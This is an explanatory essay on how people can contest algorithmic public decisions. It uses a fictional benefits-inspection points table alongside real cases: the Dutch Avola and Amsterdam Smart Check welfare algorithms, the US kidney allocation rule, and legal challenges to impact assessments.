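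People may not bother to check even simple steps. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest showing the cited passage next to each statement and asking readers to confirm an important provision before they start drafting. An assistant for benefit recipients could likewise start by showing the cleaner the three facts on record and asking her whether each is true. That would take her less than a minute, and if the city had recorded a move that never happened, she would probably notice.

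## How can an objection to an assumption change the decision?

Suppose the cleaner in the fictional city appeals against her inspection because she thinks it is unfair to give anyone 2 points for irregular income. The official who hears the appeal has to judge her case by the same points table she objects to. The official compares her records with the table and finds that the inspection was correct.

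A sympathetic official could ignore the 2 points just for her. But other casual workers with the same record would still be inspected, which would be unfair to them. An apology would not change the rule either. Even if the city apologised to all 700 correctly paid people with irregular income whom it inspects, the next casual worker would still start with 2 points.

### Why appeals rarely reach the rule

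Most of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed envisaged people contesting automated decisions through the same procedures as human ones. These are internal review, in which the organisation that made the decision looks at it again, and external review by a separate body such as an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Some submissions wanted people to be able to contest an algorithm's training data and decision rules too, but several doubted that individuals could do this. Deakin University thought it might require new institutions that people could use collectively as well as individually. The information commissioner's office in the state of Victoria suggested that people whom an algorithm might affect in future should also be able to contest it. That would include the cleaner's neighbour, who has never claimed benefits.

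Individual complaints could still change a rule if someone noticed a pattern in them. Workshops described in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) suggest how a pattern might go unnoticed. The researchers studied Avola, a program that applies the written law on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality. They worked with eight people from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. The researchers drew a map of the system, mostly from its entry in the municipality's algorithm register, and six of the eight participants corrected and extended it.

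A complaint about a decision goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. According to an internal assessment that the municipality shared with the researchers, nobody tracked Avola's error rates. Staff might therefore resolve each complaint well without noticing that many had the same cause. Nobody would then ask the developer to correct the program, and the faulty rule would stay in use. De Troya and colleagues describe this as a possible failure, not one they observed.

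The municipal staff also added to the map who can change the system, which the register had left out. Aldermen, local politicians who answer to the city council, commission systems like Avola and approve or reject them before use. Someone who read the register and disagreed with an assumption would not have learned that she should write to an alderman. One of the ombudsman's researchers said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

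The fictional city could address part of this problem at little expense by recording which step each complaint disputes, publishing the totals every year, and requiring whoever is responsible for the points table to reply. Thirty complaints about irregular income would not prove the 2 points wrong, but someone with the power to change the points would have to defend them.

### Which forum can change what

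| The cleaner's objection | Where to take it | What can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never moved | Internal review | Her record and score | The reviewer works for the city |
| The program added her points wrongly | Internal review, then an ombudsman | Everyone's score, if somebody looks beyond her file | Staff may correct only her case |
| It is illegal to score people on their income pattern | A court | The rule | Cost, and a bad rule may be legal |
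| The rule is legal but unfair | The city council | The rule, for any reason a majority accepts | Most voters have steady wages |
| The city is about to adopt an unfair rule | A public consultation or citizens' panel | The proposal | The city may ignore the advice |

The Finnish tribunal could stop the credit scoring because the scoring broke discrimination law. A court will rarely decide whether finding one more overpayment is worth 6.3 more mistaken inspections, because no law sets that ratio. But the city council can change the threshold simply because residents find the ratio too high, and it can pay for phone calls instead of home inspections.

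Several submissions to the Australian consultation pointed out that courts are expensive and that legal aid services are short of money. Some suggested class actions, in which many people share one case. Class actions suit objections to a rule particularly well, because an algorithm often affects people as members of a group.

### Disputes that end in a political argument

The city council can't usefully debate the 2 points while people still disagree about what the computer did. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, August 2026) proposes a way to separate the two disputes. The paper is about deliberative polls, in which people consider arguments before they vote. If thousands of people submit arguments, nobody can read them all, and whoever selects the arguments each voter sees can influence the result. Syed and colleagues want the selection to follow a published rule.

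Voters endorse an argument by citing it when they vote. Anyone can also link two arguments by stating that one supports or rebuts the other. An argument's score is

score = E + α × S + β × R

E is the number of endorsements the argument has. S is the total endorsements of the arguments it supports, and R is the same total for the arguments it rebuts. The weights α and β determine how much the support and rebuttal links count.

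In one of the paper's examples, a city asks residents whether to extend its night buses. The most popular argument against, with 39 endorsements, is that the subsidy would compete with school repairs. The table shows the arguments in favour, with α at 0.5 and two values of β.

| Argument in favour | Endorsements | Score if β = 0.5 | Score if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 23:00 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
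| Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes | 31 | 35.5 | 40 |
| The city already has the buses, so the extra cost is small | 12 | 31.5 | 51 |
| Most shift workers have low incomes | 4 | 27 | 27 |
| Fewer cars at night means lower emissions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If each voter sees two arguments in favour, a β of 0.5 selects the ones about stranded workers and crashes. A voter who prefers arguments that answer the other side can set β to 1. The argument about cost then comes first, because it rebuts the objection about school repairs.

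Suppose a voter asks why she never saw the argument about emissions. She can recompute every score from public records, and Syed and colleagues say her dispute must end in one of three ways. An endorsement count may be wrong, which she can check in those records. A link, signed by its author, may be wrong. Or she may disagree with the policy, meaning the weights or the number of arguments shown, which she must contest openly as a political question. If a learned model had chosen the arguments, she could not tell which of these was the problem, and her complaint would become a lasting grievance against whoever runs the poll.

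Syed and colleagues therefore treat recomputation as a condition for using a system at all. They compare it to the secret ballot, which people defend for reasons other than accuracy in measuring opinion. In about 17,000 simulated polls, the rule's selections covered only roughly 3 percentage points less of the available reasons than those of a benchmark method that could use each argument's topic. But the voters were simulated, and Syed and colleagues did not examine whether counting endorsements puts minority views at a disadvantage.

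The first two endings also apply well to the points table. The cleaner can show that a record is false or that the sum is wrong. But her records are private, so her neighbour could not recompute her score without something like the cryptographic proofs of Kroll and colleagues.

The third ending applies less well here, because the cleaner can't set her own points as a voter who dislikes the weights in a deliberative poll can. If she could, she would give irregular income no points, but so would someone who hides earnings. The city needs one rule for everybody, so a dispute about the policy ends only when someone with authority decides it. Syed and colleagues' proposal makes clear what that person has to decide. Once a recomputation confirms the cleaner's score, the city can't respond to her objection by offering to check her file again.

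### Who should get a kidney

American kidney transplants are a case where such a political argument took place before a rule came into force. Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and campaigners rewrote the algorithm that offers donated kidneys to people on the national waiting list. When Robinson gave a talk about the process for the research institute Data & Society, more than 100,000 people were waiting and the algorithm arranged about 15,000 transplants a year.

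Laypeople had taken part in a similar choice before. In the early 1960s, Belding Scribner, a doctor in Washington State, had four dialysis machines and far more patients than the machines could treat. Doctors decided who was medically suitable, and a committee of laypeople chose among those patients. The committee seems to have preferred men who earned an income and had families to support, and the public found its choices too arbitrary. It decided individual cases without a fixed rule, whereas laypeople in the kidney debate helped to decide the rule itself.

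The old algorithm for allocating kidneys wasted some organs. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), it might give a young donor's kidney to an older patient with a low life expectancy. A young patient might get an older donor's kidney and later need another transplant. The first serious proposal was therefore to give kidneys to the people who would gain the most years of life from them.

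Saving more years of life is hard to object to until people see who would lose. A separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulated the proposal and published the results. The share of transplants going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share for people over 50 would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, spoke at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. He and his daughters had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He said he had put off needing a transplant by looking after himself, and the new rule would punish him for no longer being young when he needed one. The committees rejected the proposal.

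The next proposal reserved the best 20% of kidneys for the youngest and healthiest patients and matched the other 80% to patients of about the donor's age. It was meant to leave everyone's chance of a transplant unchanged and affect only which kidney they got. The committees rejected this too, because matching by age was discriminatory.

The rule that took effect in December 2014 dropped age-matching for 80% of kidneys and went back mostly to waiting time. It also counted waiting time from when a patient begins to need dialysis, instead of when they join the list. The old starting point favoured people with good healthcare because they joined earlier. The gap between racial groups in the chance of getting a transplant then narrowed considerably.

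The full rules were public, but Robinson said in his talk that five closely printed pages of them give little idea of where the kidneys go. The simulation made the main assumption visible by showing its results for each age group. The fictional city could do the same by running its points table on last year's recipients and publishing the inspection rates for both income groups before the council votes.

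Patients also had formal power. Under the current bylaws of the organisation that makes the rules, transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the algorithm. Not everyone ended up agreeing, but Robinson's impression was that years of argument wore people down until they accepted a compromise they had helped to make.

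The debate missed at least one important assumption. The system offered organs first within fixed geographic zones, and a patient's zone affected their chance of getting a kidney more than any other factor that was not supposed to matter. Robinson found hardly any discussion of this in thousands of pages of documents. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued because a lung from a donor in nearby New Jersey could go to someone much further away. In less than a week, under pressure from the courts, the transplant network replaced the zone with circles around the donor's hospital. A long public debate about some steps of an algorithm can evidently distract people from other steps, and they then need a court or another forum that did not set the original agenda.

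### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Benefit recipients in Amsterdam could also object to an algorithm, Smart Check, before the city used it, but they could only give advice. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms, describes the case. Smart Check scored new welfare applications to decide which ones the city should investigate. It was eventually supposed to replace the caseworkers who made that first selection.

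Amsterdam was unusually careful with its welfare fraud model, Smart Check. The city tested it repeatedly for bias and chose a type of model that people can understand fairly easily. Rotterdam, by contrast, had never run code to test whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups more often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file, and the city trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations. When a reporter asked for the code and documents in 2023, Amsterdam handed over everything at once, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

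In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, their advocates and others. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer facts and to leave out age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued anyway. In *Slimme Check* (2024), a short notice about the project, Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm. The council did influence the choice of facts, but that description does not convey that it wanted the project to end.

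In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then changed how heavily different past cases counted in training, after which the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

The pilot with real applications ran from April to July 2023, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and staff reviewed them too. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than the caseworkers did but flagged more, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed a closer look. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

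The Participation Council got the outcome it wanted, but more because of the pilot's results than because of its objection. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued without settling whether it may profile applicants at all. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, considered that a political question. But the city had told the elected council about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work.

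The selection was still unfair after the city stopped the pilot, because it went back to relying on its caseworkers. While testing the model, the city had also found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory.

The kidney debate changed the central rule, whereas the Participation Council changed only some of the inputs. The American patients had seats on the board and a published simulation to argue from. They also had an easier request, because the debate was only about how to allocate kidneys. The Participation Council wanted the city to abandon the project, which an advisory body has little chance of achieving against the people building it.

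### Impact assessments need someone who can enforce them

Many governments want organisations to consider such objections in an impact assessment, a document describing a system's likely effects. The register entry for Avola listed two assessments by the municipality, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights, but not their findings. De Troya and colleagues were able to read the second. In it, the municipality was asked how it measured errors and answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. An outsider would have wanted to ask how the municipality knew this without counting the errors, but could only have seen the document by making a freedom of information request, which the civil society participants thought most citizens would find difficult.

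Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* that an assessment has little effect unless the public can make demands based on it. Companies may have to answer to a regulator, but Metcalf and colleagues ask who makes the regulator do its job. In US environmental law, opponents of a development can go to court if its assessment is inadequate. Most developments are never challenged in court, but the possibility sets a minimum standard of care for all of them.

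They identify three obstacles to doing the same for algorithms in the United States. People often lack documents about the system. They may also lack standing, the right to bring a case, which requires showing that the system harmed them. And the two sides' experts may disagree about how the system works, or the court may not admit their evidence. In one case, Black video creators accused YouTube of restricting their videos because of race. The court would not consider the claim without evidence of intentional discrimination, which is hard to find when the company does not publish how it moderates content.

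Metcalf and colleagues compare two remedies for discrimination by algorithms. A New York City law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to tell applicants about them and publish independent bias audits, and it lets people sue if employers don't comply. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta paid a fine and agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts. The settlement gave users who had missed out on the adverts no more information and no right to sue. It may have fixed that problem, but the New York law makes it easier for people to find later ones.

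If people had a right to sue over a poor assessment, the fictional city would have to count the mistaken inspections and publish the number, which the cleaner could take to the city council. The city could still assess the rule honestly and keep the 2 points.

### Who takes part, with what power, and how fast

Public debate favours people with time. Robinson points out that the patients who come to a meeting on a Tuesday evening probably have better access to care than most. A cleaner, for example, may be at work then. Dialysis patients at least spent about 12 hours a week in clinics, where they had time to think about the system and met the doctors who helped make the rules.

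Other residents can't easily speak for the cleaner. A study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, found that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust such systems, even when the researchers rewarded them for realistic estimates. A well-meaning citizens' panel drawn at random from the whole population could therefore still misjudge her interests. The same study found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly, so offering one would not make up for the city leaving them out.

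Reserved seats, like those on the transplant board, can make participation less unequal. Robinson would start by going to where the affected people are and asking each of them who else should be heard, which can also help. Participation would still be unequal, but less so than if the city consulted nobody and its staff and suppliers chose the points by themselves.

Amsterdam's case shows that a city can consult people and then go ahead despite their objections. A veto for the Participation Council would have prevented this, but it would also have let 15 unelected people overrule the city's elected politicians. It might be better to let such a body force a public vote in the elected council before a system goes into use. The aldermen would then have had to defend Smart Check in public, and IJmker and her colleagues could have debated profiling before the city had spent most of the money.

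Debate also takes time. The kidney rule took about ten years, and meanwhile the old algorithm continued to waste organs. One respondent to the Australian consultation feared that many objections at once could block decisions and cause hardship to the people waiting for them. The city can avoid some of this delay by correcting wrong records immediately and reviewing the rule separately, perhaps once a year. Having an alternative ready also helps, as when ministers replaced the A-level grades within four days.

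How much harm a delay causes depends on what happens in the meantime. Surgeons can't leave a donated kidney unused while a committee deliberates, so some rule has to apply every day, even if most people think it is a bad one. The fictional city can wait, because it can telephone people with irregular income instead of sending an inspector while the council debates the 2 points. It might find a few overpayments later as a result.
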